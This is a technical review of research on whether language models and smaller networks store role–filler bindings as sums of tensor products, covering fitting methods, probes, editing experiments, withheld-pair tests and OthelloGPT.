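This is a tensor product with infinitely wide roles. Schlag and colleagues discuss methods that approximate φ with a finite number of random features, and note that these methods match the capacity of softmax only as that number goes to infinity.

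The algebra correctly describes what a head returns, and it explains why softmax attention can store so many more pairs than linear attention, but it doesn't show how the model stores them. A transformer never builds the infinite table. It keeps a list of keys and values, and a key is connected to its value only because both came from the same token. The head multiplies values by scores when it reads the list, and this leaves no bound vector behind.

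The reply also defines a VSA too broadly. An ordinary computer memory returns the content stored at an address, and one can write it as a sum of outer products too, with a separate dimension for every address. If that is enough for a VSA, every lookup table is one, and the comparison no longer predicts anything about transformers. A pointer certainly binds in the broad sense of recording which items belong together. But it doesn't let a single vector hold several pairs and still give each one back, which is the property that made the engineered schemes interesting.

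The difference matters to anyone who edits or monitors a model. With pointers, replacing one token's vector should change only one pair, as it did when Feng and Steinhardt moved countries between prompts. In a shared sum, every pair is stored in the same numbers, so careless editing of one would disturb the rest. The two schemes should also fail differently as a text gets longer. Retrieval from a fixed-width sum gets worse with every added pair, even if the roles are as distinct as the space allows. A pointer should fail mainly when two addresses are similar. Existing experiments with long lists don't separate these causes, because list numbers become harder to tell apart as the list grows. A fairer test would add pairs while keeping their addresses equally easy to distinguish.

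## Sentence vectors approximated by sums of role–filler products

Tags, list numbers and pointers all work because each token keeps its own vector. That makes them a poor test of the VSA account, since multiplication is only useful when several role–filler pairs have to share one vector. The fairest test is a vector that represents a whole list or sentence. If a network can recover "the spy helped the poet" from one vector, and never confuses it with "the poet helped the spy", it can't just be adding word vectors, with or without tags, because both sentences would have the same sum.

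Some networks are designed to represent a whole sentence as one vector. Sentence embedding models do this so that search programs can compare texts. In other networks, an encoder compresses the input into one vector and a decoder generates the output from it. Ordinary language models have no such bottleneck, but the vector for the period at the end of a sentence contains most of the sentence. The period is the first token whose vector can include information from every word.

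### Fitting the formula

The method begins with a guess about roles. For the list Q, M, Z, the fillers are the letters and the roles might be "first", "second" and "third". The researcher then trains a small model of the form

E = W(Σ_i f_i ⊗ r_i) + b

to match the network's own vector for the same list. The sum is a tensor product representation, laid out as one long row of numbers. The matrix W converts it to the width of the network's vector, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b to make the squared error small, and leaves the network itself alone.

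The researcher then replaces the encoder's output with E, runs the decoder on it, and counts how often the decoder's whole output is right. This test is more demanding than a linear probe, which needs to extract only one property, because E must contain everything the decoder relies on.

W makes the formula flexible, but it doesn't let it imitate just anything. Suppose A, B and C are the numbers 1, 2 and 3, so that the list CA is simply (3,1), and let W turn (x,y) into (x + y, x − y). CA becomes (4,2) and CB becomes (5,1), and nobody would spot the letters in those numbers. But changing the second letter from A to B always adds (1,−1), whatever the first letter is. With left-to-right roles, the formula likewise requires that

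E(Q,M,Z) − E(Q,S) + E(V,S) = E(V,M,Z)

A network that encoded "M after Q" in its own special way would break this rule.

*RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method and reproduced a recurrent network's vectors for lists of digits with over 99 per cent accuracy. The vectors from four sentence encoders of the time, however, looked much like plain sums of word vectors. In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (Soulos, McCoy and colleagues, 2019), the fitted model learned its own roles. It reached 95 per cent accuracy on a task of turning commands into actions, compared with at most 44 per cent with any hand-made set of roles.

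The largest application so far is *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), which calls the method DISCOVER. It notes that all the major VSAs are special cases of the formula, so we can't tell from a good fit which VSA a network resembles. McCoy and colleagues don't consider this a problem, because their hypothesis is about what the schemes share, which is multiplying roles by fillers and adding the results. They also describe only the structure of the finished vectors, and don't claim that any network computes a tensor product. They compare this to a biologist describing a complete feather without studying how feathers grow.

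### Lists of letters

McCoy and colleagues first trained small networks to copy a list of up to six letters, reverse it, or interleave it by taking letters alternately from the start and the end. They used plain feed-forward networks, recurrent networks and transformers, ten for each task.

The ordinary transformer is an easy case because its decoder can attend to a separate vector for every letter. The formula fitted those vectors well with just one role–filler pair each, so no vector had to combine several pairs. The "bottleneck transformer" was built as a harder case. Its decoder can use only the 64-number vector at the first letter, so that vector has to encode all the letters and their order.

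Sums of role–filler products did approximate the sentence vectors, as the formula predicts. The best roles were "bidirectional", giving a letter's position counted from both ends of the list. With these roles, average accuracy was above 0.99 for every combination of network and task except the bottleneck transformer on reversal, which averaged 0.973. The fitted fillers and roles had 20 numbers each, so W compressed their 400-entry outer product into 64 numbers, much as a VSA does.

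The control is the "bag of words", which gives every letter the same role r. The sum then becomes (Σ_i f_i) ⊗ r, which is the superposition catastrophe again, and the fit was poor on all three tasks. The fit was at least reasonably good for networks trained instead to sort letters into alphabetical order, where the original order doesn't matter. So the researcher's choice of roles doesn't by itself make a vector appear to encode order, and networks seem to store order mainly when the task requires it.

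A fit might also improve just because more roles mean more numbers to adjust. McCoy and colleagues checked this with roles defined by a letter's two neighbours, such as "between Q and Z". The 729 roles of this kind did worse than the 21 bidirectional roles in every case.

The best one-directional roles depended on the task. Counting positions from the left generally worked better for networks trained to copy, and counting from the right for networks trained to reverse. These networks learned roles suited to the task they were trained on, whereas a VSA designer chooses roles in advance and can use them for any task.

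### The vector at the period

Language models have no decoder that reads only the period, so McCoy and colleagues trained one to feed the fitted vectors into. Their "period-unpacking model" is a six-layer transformer that receives a language model's vector for the period and is trained to output the words before it. They did this for seven models, including Gemma-3-27b, Llama-3.1-8b and the much older GPT-2-XL, at five layers of each.

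The unpacking model was always right on sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". It was typically right more than 85 per cent of the time on lists of three to five nouns, and more than half the time on longer sentences with constructions such as subordinate clauses and passives. These scores are high, because one wrong word counted as failure. They show that the period's vector contains most of the sentence, in order.

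The formula then approximated those vectors well enough for the unpacking model to work from the approximations. With the roles subject, verb and object, the model unpacked every short sentence correctly. With bidirectional roles, it unpacked the lists of nouns as accurately as it did from the real vectors. Roles that named the preceding word did substantially worse on the lists, even though there were 301 of them and only 12 bidirectional roles.

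For the longer sentences, McCoy and colleagues compared bidirectional roles, which are based on linear order, with syntactic roles, which give a word's place in the grammatical tree. The bidirectional roles fit clearly better. This might have been because the unpacking model had learned to write words in linear order and didn't need grammar, so they trained new unpacking models to write out a parse of the sentence instead. The bidirectional roles still fit better. At the period, then, these models seem to store something closer to "fourth word from the left" than "adjective of the subject".

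In the same experiment, the unpacking model oddly did better with fitted vectors than with the real ones it was trained on. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, its accuracy was 0.71 with real vectors and 0.96 with fitted ones. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the language model's vectors have the role–filler structure only approximately, and that the formula supplies a clean version of it. That seems plausible, but the formula also has an unfair advantage because it builds each vector from the actual words of the sentence. It can restore a word that was too weakly represented in the language model's own vector to be recovered, much as a clean-up memory would.

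Zhang and McCoy measured the fit more directly, using R², the share of the variation in the vectors that the formula accounts for. Their sentences all had the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. R² was between 0.90 and 0.94 for three embedding models, and between 0.64 and 0.74 for the last-layer period vectors of three language models. Zhang and McCoy suggest that the language models score lower because they were not trained to represent a sentence in the period's vector.

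Only three words differ between these sentences, and the fitted model could give each word in each role whatever contribution worked best. The variation it leaves unexplained, 36 per cent for OLMo-2-13B, must therefore depend on particular combinations of words, unless training fell short of the best fit. If the sentence vectors were pure sums of role–filler products, none of the variation would depend on such combinations.

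But the variation that R² counts as unexplained can be large and still make no difference to what the network does. In one of Zhang and McCoy's small recurrent networks, trained to reverse lists of digits, the formula accounted for only 83 per cent of the variation, yet the decoder got every list right.

### Getting the fillers back out

If a vector really is W applied to a tensor product, then unbinding should work on it. Zhang and McCoy tried this by building linear probes from the fitted formula, without training them. To find the subject of a sentence from its vector h, they

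1. subtract b and apply an approximate inverse of W, which gives an estimate of the table Σ f_i ⊗ r_i;
2. multiply the table by the dual vector for "subject", which gives an estimate of the filler;
3. take the dot product of that estimate with every known filler, and choose the largest.

The second step is Smolensky's unbinding and the third is a clean-up memory. The first two steps and the dot products are linear, so together they form a single matrix, like an ordinary probe. On EmbeddingGemma, the constructed and trained probes for subject, verb and object were all at least 99.8 per cent accurate. On ModernBERT, the constructed subject probe scored 90 per cent and the trained one 99 per cent. On the third embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, all three constructed probes scored above 98 per cent.

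The delicate part is inverting W. For the digit lists, the fitted table had 4,096 entries and the network's vector had 256, so no exact inverse exists. Zhang and McCoy used

W⁺ = (WᵀW + λI)⁻¹Wᵀ

where λ limits how much the inverse can amplify directions that W nearly erases. They found that the choice of λ was crucial. In one trial W was square, 400 by 400, and its ordinary inverse recovered the tables from the formula's own output but not from the network's vectors, even though the two were closely correlated. Plate had the same trouble with exact inverses in HRR. Zhang and McCoy offer no principled explanation of why the damped inverse works as well as it does, though they suspect that the real tables occupy only a small part of the available space.

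Linear unbinding can also fail to recover information that the decoder can read. In a GRU recurrent network trained to reverse lists, the trained probe identified the first digit correctly only 59 per cent of the time, and the constructed probe 57 per cent. Yet the network's decoder, given vectors from the formula, produced the whole list correctly more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The first digit must have been in the vector, and the decoder must have read it nonlinearly. Success with a constructed probe shows that an outsider can unbind the vector, but not whether the network does.

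Two other methods follow from the same formula. One is the analogy. If we take the vector for "the doctor will help the nurse", subtract it from the vector for "the lawyer will help the nurse", and add the difference to "the doctor will see the chef", we should get "the lawyer will see the chef". In the formula everything cancels except

W((lawyer − doctor) ⊗ subject)

so one can compute the difference without running the model on the first two sentences. Differences that Zhang and McCoy computed this way found the right sentence at least as often as differences between real vectors.

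The other is the sparse autoencoder, which interpretability researchers use to split a model's vector into a small number of active "features". Zhang and McCoy built one from the formula, with a feature for each pair such as "actor as subject". The quality score below is the chance that a feature is more active on a sentence that contains its pair than on one that doesn't.

| Model | R² of the formula | R² of the constructed autoencoder | Feature quality |
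|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.94 | 0.93 | 99.8% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.92 | 0.97 | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.90 | 0.92 | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.71 | 0.99 | 94.9% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.64 | 0.98 | 99.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.74 | 0.98 | 99.9% |

For the language models, the autoencoder reconstructs the vectors far better than the formula it came from, because it starts from the model's own vector and can give each feature any strength. The formula starts from the words and treats each pair as present or absent. The high figures in the third column therefore show that the formula picks out useful directions, but they provide little evidence about whether the vector is a plain sum along them.

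### Replacing every input vector in GPT-OSS

The period experiments used a newly trained network to read the fitted vectors, so they don't show whether the language model itself uses the structure. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this gap. To address it, they ran GPT-OSS-20b on six tasks and replaced its vectors for the varying part of the prompt, at every token and in all 25 layers, with vectors from the formula. GPT-OSS then had to produce its answer from the replacements.

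The tasks were short sums such as 7 + −6 × 3, syllogisms, small Python programs, and three ways of rewriting a sentence: from active to passive, from past to present, and from statement to question. GPT-OSS was right 76 per cent of the time on the syllogisms and at least 94 per cent of the time on the rest. (The experiment took over 3,000 hours of processor time on high-end chips, which is why there is only one model in it.)

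Here the fit has to cover the vectors of ordinary tokens, and it isn't obvious how many role–filler pairs each vector should contain. McCoy and colleagues tried two answers. In the first, a token's vector contains only that token and its role. In the second, it also contains every earlier token. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "poet" would then contain "spy", with a role that records the positions of both "spy" and the vector, something like "subject noun, relative to the object noun". They tested both answers with roles based on linear order and with roles designed for the task, such as "second letter of the list x".

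Task-specific roles with all the earlier tokens did best on every task. With the replacements, GPT-OSS's average accuracy differed from its accuracy without them by at most 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. This is the strongest evidence so far that a language model can compute with sums of role–filler products.

Some comparisons were close, though. On the three language tasks, linear order was only slightly worse than grammatical roles. On the Python programs, a single pair per token with 99 task-specific roles slightly outperformed linear order with all earlier tokens, which used 1,329 roles. Much of what GPT-OSS needs to run a short program can evidently stay in separate token vectors, as we would expect from the work on tags and pointers. The researchers' own parser assigned the roles, so the experiment doesn't address how GPT-OSS works out that "spy" is the subject.

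### Editing one part of the sum

A sum allows one to take out a single term and put in another. If the vector for Q, M, Z is a sum of three products, then

target(Q,M,Z) − W(Z ⊗ third) + W(U ⊗ third)

should behave like the vector for Q, M, U. The first term is the network's real vector, and the other two come from the formula. Soulos and colleagues introduced this kind of edit and called it "constituent surgery".

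Editing worked almost perfectly on the small letter networks. On the period vectors, edits replaced one word at a time, and the results were nearly as good as the unpacking model's on unedited vectors. In GPT-OSS, McCoy and colleagues tested 31 kinds of edit on 100 examples each, and on average 90.3 per cent of the edits succeeded.

The most interesting edits change a word's role without changing the words themselves. For example, one edit to "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" subtracts "clever" as an adjective of the subject and adds it as an adjective of the object, in every vector that should contain the adjective. GPT-OSS then responds as if the input were "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". When the task was to change past tense to present, edits that moved an adjective between object and subject succeeded 98.0 per cent of the time. Moving a whole relative clause succeeded 95.8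 per cent of the time, even though one verb had to change from singular to plural to agree with its new noun. Other edits exchanged two numbers in a sum (97.8 per cent) or moved a letter from one Python list to another (95.0 per cent).

Perhaps such an edit just tells the model that "clever" is now the fifth word. McCoy and colleagues tested this with pairs of sentences in which the same move in linear order is a different move in grammar:

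- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian"
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian"

In both sentences, moving "popular" to "librarian" takes it from fifth place to eighth. But in the first sentence it moves from a phrase attached to the subject into the object, and in the second from the object into a phrase attached to the object. If only linear order matters, the edit made for one sentence should work on the other.

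With these sentences, each edit worked every time on its own kind of sentence and never on the other kind. The results for relative clauses were less clear-cut. When the adjective moved towards the front, the matching edit succeeded 98 to 100 per cent of the time, but the mismatched one also succeeded 39 per cent of the time in one direction and 61 per cent in the other. Grammar clearly affects whether these edits work, and linear position seems to have some effect too.

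McCoy and colleagues also repeated the edits at the affected tokens only, without updating the traces those tokens leave in later vectors. Replacing a word still worked almost as well, but changing a role worked much less well. So GPT-OSS appears to keep a word's identity mostly in the word's own vector, which fits the earlier experiments where copying one token's vector was enough to move a country from one prompt to another. It appears to spread information about structure over many vectors, so editing one token may not be enough to change who did what to whom.

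Zhang and McCoy used the same arithmetic to imitate activation patching. One prompt was "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", and the other had "actor" in place of "linguist". Ordinary patching requires running the model on both prompts, but they took the vectors from one run and computed the others by replacing "linguist as subject" with "actor as subject". Across all layers and 14 token positions, the effects of the two kinds of patch had a correlation above 0.999 in each of three language models, and differed by about 0.001 on average. Some of this agreement is to be expected, because at any given layer most positions have little effect under either method. The test is also fairly easy to pass, since a plain list with one vector for "linguist as subject" and another for "actor as subject" would do just as well.

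### Withholding pairs from the fit

That list is a problem for nearly everything above, because the formula can perfectly fit a network that has no binding operation. Suppose a network has one arbitrary vector for "cats as subject", another for "cats as object", and so on, and adds them up. The formula can fit this network by giving every filler and every role its own dimension. Each outer product then contains a single 1, and W becomes a lookup table with one column per pair.

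The remedy is to fit the formula without certain pairs and then test it on inputs that contain them. McCoy and colleagues, for example, excluded lists with A in first place or B in second from the fitting data. If the network combines letters and positions in a regular way, the vector for "A in first place" can be predicted from lists with A in other places and lists with other letters in first place. This prediction isn't possible if each pair has an arbitrary vector.

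The baseline for the results is a generous form of guessing. Suppose three letters of a list are in places where they never appeared in the data used for the fit. The guesser is given the three remaining letters and the three empty places, and has one chance in 3! = 6 of matching them all correctly. With n new pairs, the chance is 1/n!.

To check the reasoning, they built two artificial networks, one that used a tensor product and one that used an arbitrary vector for each role–filler pair. The formula fitted both networks well when the fitting data included every pair. When some pairs were left out, it still worked on the first network but failed completely on the second.

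Real networks mostly behaved like the first, but only after McCoy and colleagues changed the fitting method. They added a penalty that pushes whole dimensions of the filler and role vectors to zero, which leaves less room for a lookup table. The accuracies listed in the table are for the examples they used to set the penalty's strength.

| Vectors | New pairs per example | Guessing | No penalty | With penalty |
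|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period, Gemma-3 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| Period, Llama-3.1 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Period, OLMo-2 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| Bottleneck transformer, interleaving | 2 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| GPT-OSS, syllogisms | 2 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS, Python | 2 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS, active to passive | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS, arithmetic | 2 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.43 |

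On a separate set of withheld pairs, the period vectors again did far better than chance in all seven language models, except in some first layers. GPT-OSS also did far better than chance on everything but arithmetic. It may have failed on arithmetic because there were only ten digits to fit, and three of them were withheld in each position. Even so, the failure means that the earlier good fit on arithmetic is not evidence of regular binding.

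The zeros in the fourth column mean that what the formula learned about the period vectors without the penalty was useless for new pairs, however well it did on familiar ones. A high score on familiar pairs, which is what most of the experiments report, is therefore weak evidence for binding until someone also tests the formula on new pairs. The penalty can't create regularity that isn't in the vectors, as the artificial network with arbitrary pairs confirms.

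Zhang and McCoy tested the approximation on unseen role–filler pairs in embedding models by withholding seven nouns from the subject role and seven others from the object role. R² averaged 0.951 on sentences containing at least one withheld pair, compared with 0.973 on sentences with only familiar pairs. The drop is small, but R² could stay high even if the fit got the roles wrong. If "artist" contributes much the same to a sentence's vector whether it is subject or object, as it would in a bag of words, then a fit that has seen "artist" only as an object will still predict most of the vector for a sentence with "artist" as subject. Their test on digit lists avoids this problem because the decoder has to put every digit in the right position. With six pairs withheld, the formula produced the right list 94 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 82 per cent for a GRU that copies to 100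 per cent for the simplest recurrent networks.

The withheld pairs were not used in the fit, but they had all appeared in the networks' training data. The results therefore don't show whether a network can bind a filler to a role that the filler never had in training, as a VSA readily can. A network might represent the combinations from its training data in a regular way and still fail to represent new ones. McCoy and colleagues raise this possibility because networks often fail on new combinations. They cite experiments by Kim and Linzen in which networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object.

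## What a good tensor-product fit can and cannot distinguish

The formula W(Σ_i f_i ⊗ r_i) + b fits many sentence vectors well. But because training can set the fillers, the roles and W freely, the formula can reproduce several different schemes, including some with no binding operation. Working through these schemes shows which ones a good fit excludes and which need a further test.

### What the formula includes

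The outer product of a filler with entries (a, b) and a role with entries (c, d) has four entries, ac, ad, bc and bd. The elementwise product used in MAP and the circular convolution used in HRR are both linear functions of these entries, so W can produce either one, and both architectures fit the formula exactly.

Matrix binding fits too. Let W_1 be the part of W that multiplies ac and bc, and W_2 the part that multiplies ad and bd. Then

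W(f ⊗ r) = (cW_1 + dW_2) f

so fixing the role fixes a matrix, which the formula applies to the filler. If square = (1,0) and circle = (0,1), their matrices are W_1 and W_2, and these can be any two matrices of the right size.

The formula can also reproduce addition. Appending a constant 1 to both vectors gives (a, b, 1) and (c, d, 1), whose outer product contains a, b, c and d as well as their products. From these, W can produce (a + c, b + d), the filler plus the role. A binding tag added to a token's vector therefore fits the formula perfectly, even though the network never multiplies a role by a filler.

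The extreme case is a lookup table that gives each filler-role pair an unrelated vector. The formula can reproduce this table whenever the fillers are linearly independent of one another and the roles are too, because their outer products are then also independent and W can map each one to any vector. Zhang and McCoy used more than enough dimensions for this, with at least 128 for each of the 82 words and four for each of the three roles. At those sizes, even the random vectors at the start of training would almost certainly be independent. W then has at least 512 columns, and only 159 different pairs occur.

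A formula this flexible requires only that each pair contribute the same vector whatever else is in the sentence. That is still a substantial claim, because a perfect fit would build the vectors for all 29,645 sentences from Zhang and McCoy's template out of 159 pair vectors and a constant. A network that stored "the actor will see the chef" as an indivisible whole would fit badly. A good fit at these sizes is therefore evidence that the pairs contribute separately, but it doesn't show whether the network produces each contribution by multiplying, adding or looking it up.

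### Several pairs in one vector

If a network adds a tag to each item and then sums the results into one vector, the sum doesn't show which tag belonged to which item. So if a decoder can recover a list's order from a single vector representing the whole list, the network must have done something other than add, and no tensor-product fit is needed to show this.

The period vectors and the single-vector letter networks pass this test. The test doesn't apply to the ordinary letter transformers, which McCoy and colleagues fitted with one pair per vector, or to the version of the GPT-OSS experiment that gave each token only its own role. In those cases, an added tag would fit as well as a product.

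A different measurement could tell the two apart even with one pair per vector. Write E(Q, first) for the vector when the letter Q is in first place, and compute

E(Q, first) − E(M, first) − E(Q, second) + E(M, second)

If the network adds tags, the terms cancel to zero, but if it multiplies them, the result is W((Q − M) ⊗ (first − second)), which is generally not zero. Feng and Steinhardt's tag swaps were a rough behavioural version of this test, and their findings favoured addition.

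### Withheld pairs

If the formula is fitted without certain filler-role pairs and still predicts them, that is evidence against the lookup table. The formula can do this only if the filler vectors span fewer dimensions than there are fillers, or the role vectors span fewer dimensions than there are roles. Suppose the letters A, B and C are represented by the numbers 1, 2 and 3. Then C's contribution in first place is three times A's. If the letters instead have linearly independent vectors, C's contribution in first place can't be worked out from those of A and B, unless the vector for "first" is a weighted sum of the vectors for other roles in which C did appear.

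This probably explains why McCoy and colleagues needed a penalty that removes whole dimensions for their fits to generalise. It also means that failure on withheld pairs, as with GPT-OSS on arithmetic, doesn't show that the network uses a lookup table, although success is good evidence of regular structure. For example, ten digits with random HRR vectors would almost certainly be linearly independent, so the formula would have no basis for predicting a withheld digit, even though convolution binds all ten in the same regular way.

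R² also gives credit for pairs the fit has already seen. In Zhang and McCoy's test on embedding models, 4,900 of the 5,145 sentences with withheld pairs contained only one, so the fit had already seen the other two. If subject, verb and object each accounted for a third of the variation, a fit that substituted the average subject for every withheld one would still score about 0.67. A better baseline would reuse what the same noun contributes as an object. The results, all above 0.93, should be compared with such baselines, but Zhang and McCoy report none. Withholding pairs did worsen the fit for EmbeddingGemma, where the share of variation left unexplained rose from 1.2 per cent on familiar pairs to 4.0 per cent on sentences with withheld ones.

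McCoy and colleagues' digit lists have a related weakness. When a list has only one new pair, their guesser has one digit left and one place to put it, so it is always right. If the lists were otherwise random, nearly nine in ten had only one new pair. The high accuracy on these lists is still evidence against a pure lookup table, which would give the fit no basis for predicting a new pair's vector. It is weaker evidence against a mixed code, with one component for "7 is present" and another, arbitrary one for "7 in second place". The period vectors are stronger evidence because the formula worked with five new pairs at once.

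### The board inside OthelloGPT

Othello offers a cleaner case because the roles and fillers are known in advance and one vector has to hold 64 pairs. OthelloGPT is an eight-layer transformer trained on 20 million game transcripts. Its input is only lists of moves, yet linear probes can read the whole board from the vector at the latest move. The probes use three directions for each of the 64 squares, for "empty", "current player" and "opponent", or 192 in all.

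Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether these directions share parts. Their probe turns the model's vector h into a table B with a linear map, B = M(h), and scores square s and colour c by

r_sᵀ B f_c

The probe has one role vector r_s for each of the 64 squares and one filler vector f_c for each of the three colours, and it uses these same vectors for every combination of square and colour. With 52 dimensions for roles and two for fillers, it matched the 99 per cent accuracy of the ordinary linear probes with 58 per cent as many parameters. Two dimensions are enough for three colours because only the differences between their scores affect the answer.

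The fit is informative because the role dimension is smaller than the number of squares. With 64 dimensions, each square could have its own, and the probe would only restate the linear probes in another form, as Lee and colleagues show. With 52, the squares have to share dimensions. This constraint is mild, since the probe reads 52 × 2 = 104 directions from the model's vector, and 64 × 2 = 128 would let it treat every square separately.

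To test whether any other compression would do as well, they compressed the linear probes with a truncated singular value decomposition, which keeps only the most important directions. With as many parameters as the tensor-product probe, the compressed probes reached 85 per cent. This control is somewhat weak. At that size it keeps only 80 directions, while the tensor-product probe has 104, and with 120 directions it reached 99 per cent. It also chooses the directions that best reproduce the linear probes' weights, whereas the tensor-product probe was trained directly to read the board. A low-rank probe trained the same way would have been a fairer comparison.

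Editing the model didn't distinguish between the two accounts either. Lee and colleagues changed the colour of one or more squares by exchanging terms such as r_s ⊗ f_c, mapped the change back into the model's vector, and compared the moves OthelloGPT then predicted to be legal with the correct ones. This produced almost no errors, but neither did adding directions from the linear probes. The edits therefore show that the model uses this board information, but they don't show that it stores the information as products.

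The most informative control is an artificial lookup table. Lee and colleagues gave each square–colour pair a random vector, added up the 64 vectors for each board, and trained the same probe on the sums. It was again 99 per cent accurate. A compact tensor-product probe can therefore be highly accurate even when the code has no shared parts.

The arrangement of the role vectors did differ between OthelloGPT and the random code. In OthelloGPT, squares that are close on the board tend to have similar role vectors. The distance between two squares in rows and columns accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in similarity (R² = 0.54). For the random code it accounted for 24 per cent, presumably because neighbouring squares often have related contents in real games. On boards with randomly coloured squares, the figure was only 3 per cent. So OthelloGPT seems to represent "opponent on D4" and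 "opponent on D5" in related ways, which an arbitrary table would not.

The similarities between fitted role vectors need careful interpretation because the factorization isn't unique. If we stretch all the role vectors in one direction and shrink M to match, every score stays the same, but the angles between the roles change. A cosine between two role vectors therefore depends partly on which of many equivalent solutions the probe's training reached, and is not a fact about OthelloGPT. The comparison with the controls is still useful, since all three probes have the same form. Lee and colleagues appropriately claim only that the linear directions can be factorized, not that the model itself represents the board in this form or computes tensor products.

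### Position stored as size

Some networks fit the tensor-product formula without storing each role in a separate subspace. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRU networks of various sizes to repeat lists of up to nine tokens from a vocabulary of 30. The smallest networks used the same direction for a token at every position and encoded the position in the vector's length.

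A small version shows how this works. Let A = (1,0) and B = (0,1), and multiply each successive item by 0.4. The list A, B, A becomes

(1,0) + 0.4·(0,1) + 0.16·(1,0) = (1.16, 0.4)

The largest entry belongs to A, so the network outputs A and subtracts (1,0), leaving (0.16, 0.4). B is now the largest, and subtracting 0.4·B leaves (0.16, 0), which is A again. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network must peel off each layer to reach the next.

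Each of the three accounts was tested by using it to replace tokens in the network's vector and checking whether the network then repeated the altered list. The table gives the share of lists the network repeated correctly at different vector widths.

| What the edit assumes | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a separate subspace for each position | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
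| a separate subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| position stored as size | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Linear probes showed the same pattern. On the 64-number networks, they recovered the whole list about 1 per cent of the time, while a probe that extracted one token after another recovered it 97 per cent of the time.

Csordás and colleagues present this as a counterexample to the idea that networks store all concepts as linear directions. Zhang and McCoy reply that tensor products can capture such a code. They point to their own GRUs and LSTMs, where the formula worked even though linear probes did poorly.

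The algebra supports this reply, because the onion is a sum of role–filler products whose roles are single numbers: 1, 0.4, 0.16 and so on. In the real networks, the scale varies from one entry to the next, so the product is elementwise. But nine roles in one dimension can't be linearly independent, so they have no dual vectors, and no linear map can unbind them. Giving the fitted roles extra dimensions doesn't help, because even if they then have duals, W can still map them onto a single line. A good fit therefore doesn't imply that Smolensky's unbinding will work on the network's vector.

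Successful edits based on one kind of code don't rule out a different code underneath. The right-hand side of the table shows that edits based on magnitude worked even in networks with 512 or more numbers in their hidden state, which keep a separate subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues suggest that a scale that fades at a different rate in each entry can imitate a network that switches groups of entries off one by one. It couldn't imitate everything, since in 64-number networks that produced the list without seeing their own previous outputs, magnitude-based edits succeeded only 41 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for edits based on pairs of neighbouring tokens.

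These were small recurrent networks with a task that suits them. An onion representation can be read only in order, which works well enough for repeating a list but poorly for answering a question about its fifth item. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn something similar, but didn't test any.

### Separate places for separate factors

A network with enough dimensions may tend to give each role its own subspace. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences generated by five independent random processes. Each token stood for a combination of five outputs, one from each process, but the model received only a number from 0 to 431, which did not show the separate outputs.

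To predict the next token, the model has to track the states of all five processes. Three numbers with a fixed total describe each state, so it varies in only two dimensions. The model could store the five states jointly, by multiplying them together, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or side by side, which takes 5 × 2 = 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the model's vectors, whereas the joint scheme would have needed 135. A wider model, with 480 numbers per vector and so more than enough room for the joint scheme, gave similar results.

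Shai and colleagues call the joint scheme a tensor product, and it would be easy to read their result as evidence against Smolensky's. But they mean a product of the five states with one another, whereas a TPR multiplies each filler by its own role and then adds. If each process is a role and its state is the filler, the side-by-side scheme is itself a TPR, with roles at right angles:

Σ_n state_n ⊗ role_n

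Multiplying by a role of this kind only puts the filler in its own slot. The result therefore fits the tensor-product formula, but it favours the simplest member of the family. The wide GRUs, which have a separate subspace for each position, support the same conclusion.

The transformers also seem to be biased towards slots early in training, even when slots don't fit the data exactly. Shai and colleagues added noise by replacing some tokens with random ones, which makes the states of the five processes depend on one another, so separate slots lose information. At every noise level, the models' representations still shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. At the higher levels, they later expanded as the models learned the information that slots lose.

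The experiment can't show whether the slots share a common code for their contents, because no filler appears in more than one role. Each state belongs to only one process, whereas a noun can be the subject of one sentence and the object of another.

### An experiment to separate the candidates

No test yet combines the strengths of these studies: fillers that occur in every role, several pairs in one vector, and measurements that don't depend on an arbitrary choice of role vectors. The formula suggests how to build one. Although the fitted roles aren't unique, the vector that "chef as subject" adds to the network's own state is well defined, up to a constant shared by all subjects. If the data include every combination of subject, verb and object, one can estimate this vector without fitting anything, by averaging the vectors of all sentences with "chef" as subject and subtracting the average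 over all sentences.

Doing this for every noun gives a set of subject contributions and a set of object contributions. Shai and colleagues used a similar procedure, varying one process while holding the others fixed, to find the subspace for each process. The next step is to measure how much the subject and object subspaces overlap. A convenient measure is the average share of a vector's squared length that remains after projection from one subspace onto the other. It is 0 for subspaces at right angles, 1 for identical ones, and about k/n for random k-dimensional subspaces of an n-dimensional space.

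The last step is to fit a linear map from each noun's subject contribution to its object contribution, using some of the nouns, and test it on the rest. There must be more nouns than dimensions, for the reason given above, and the map must predict the object contributions better than a baseline that uses the subject contributions unchanged.

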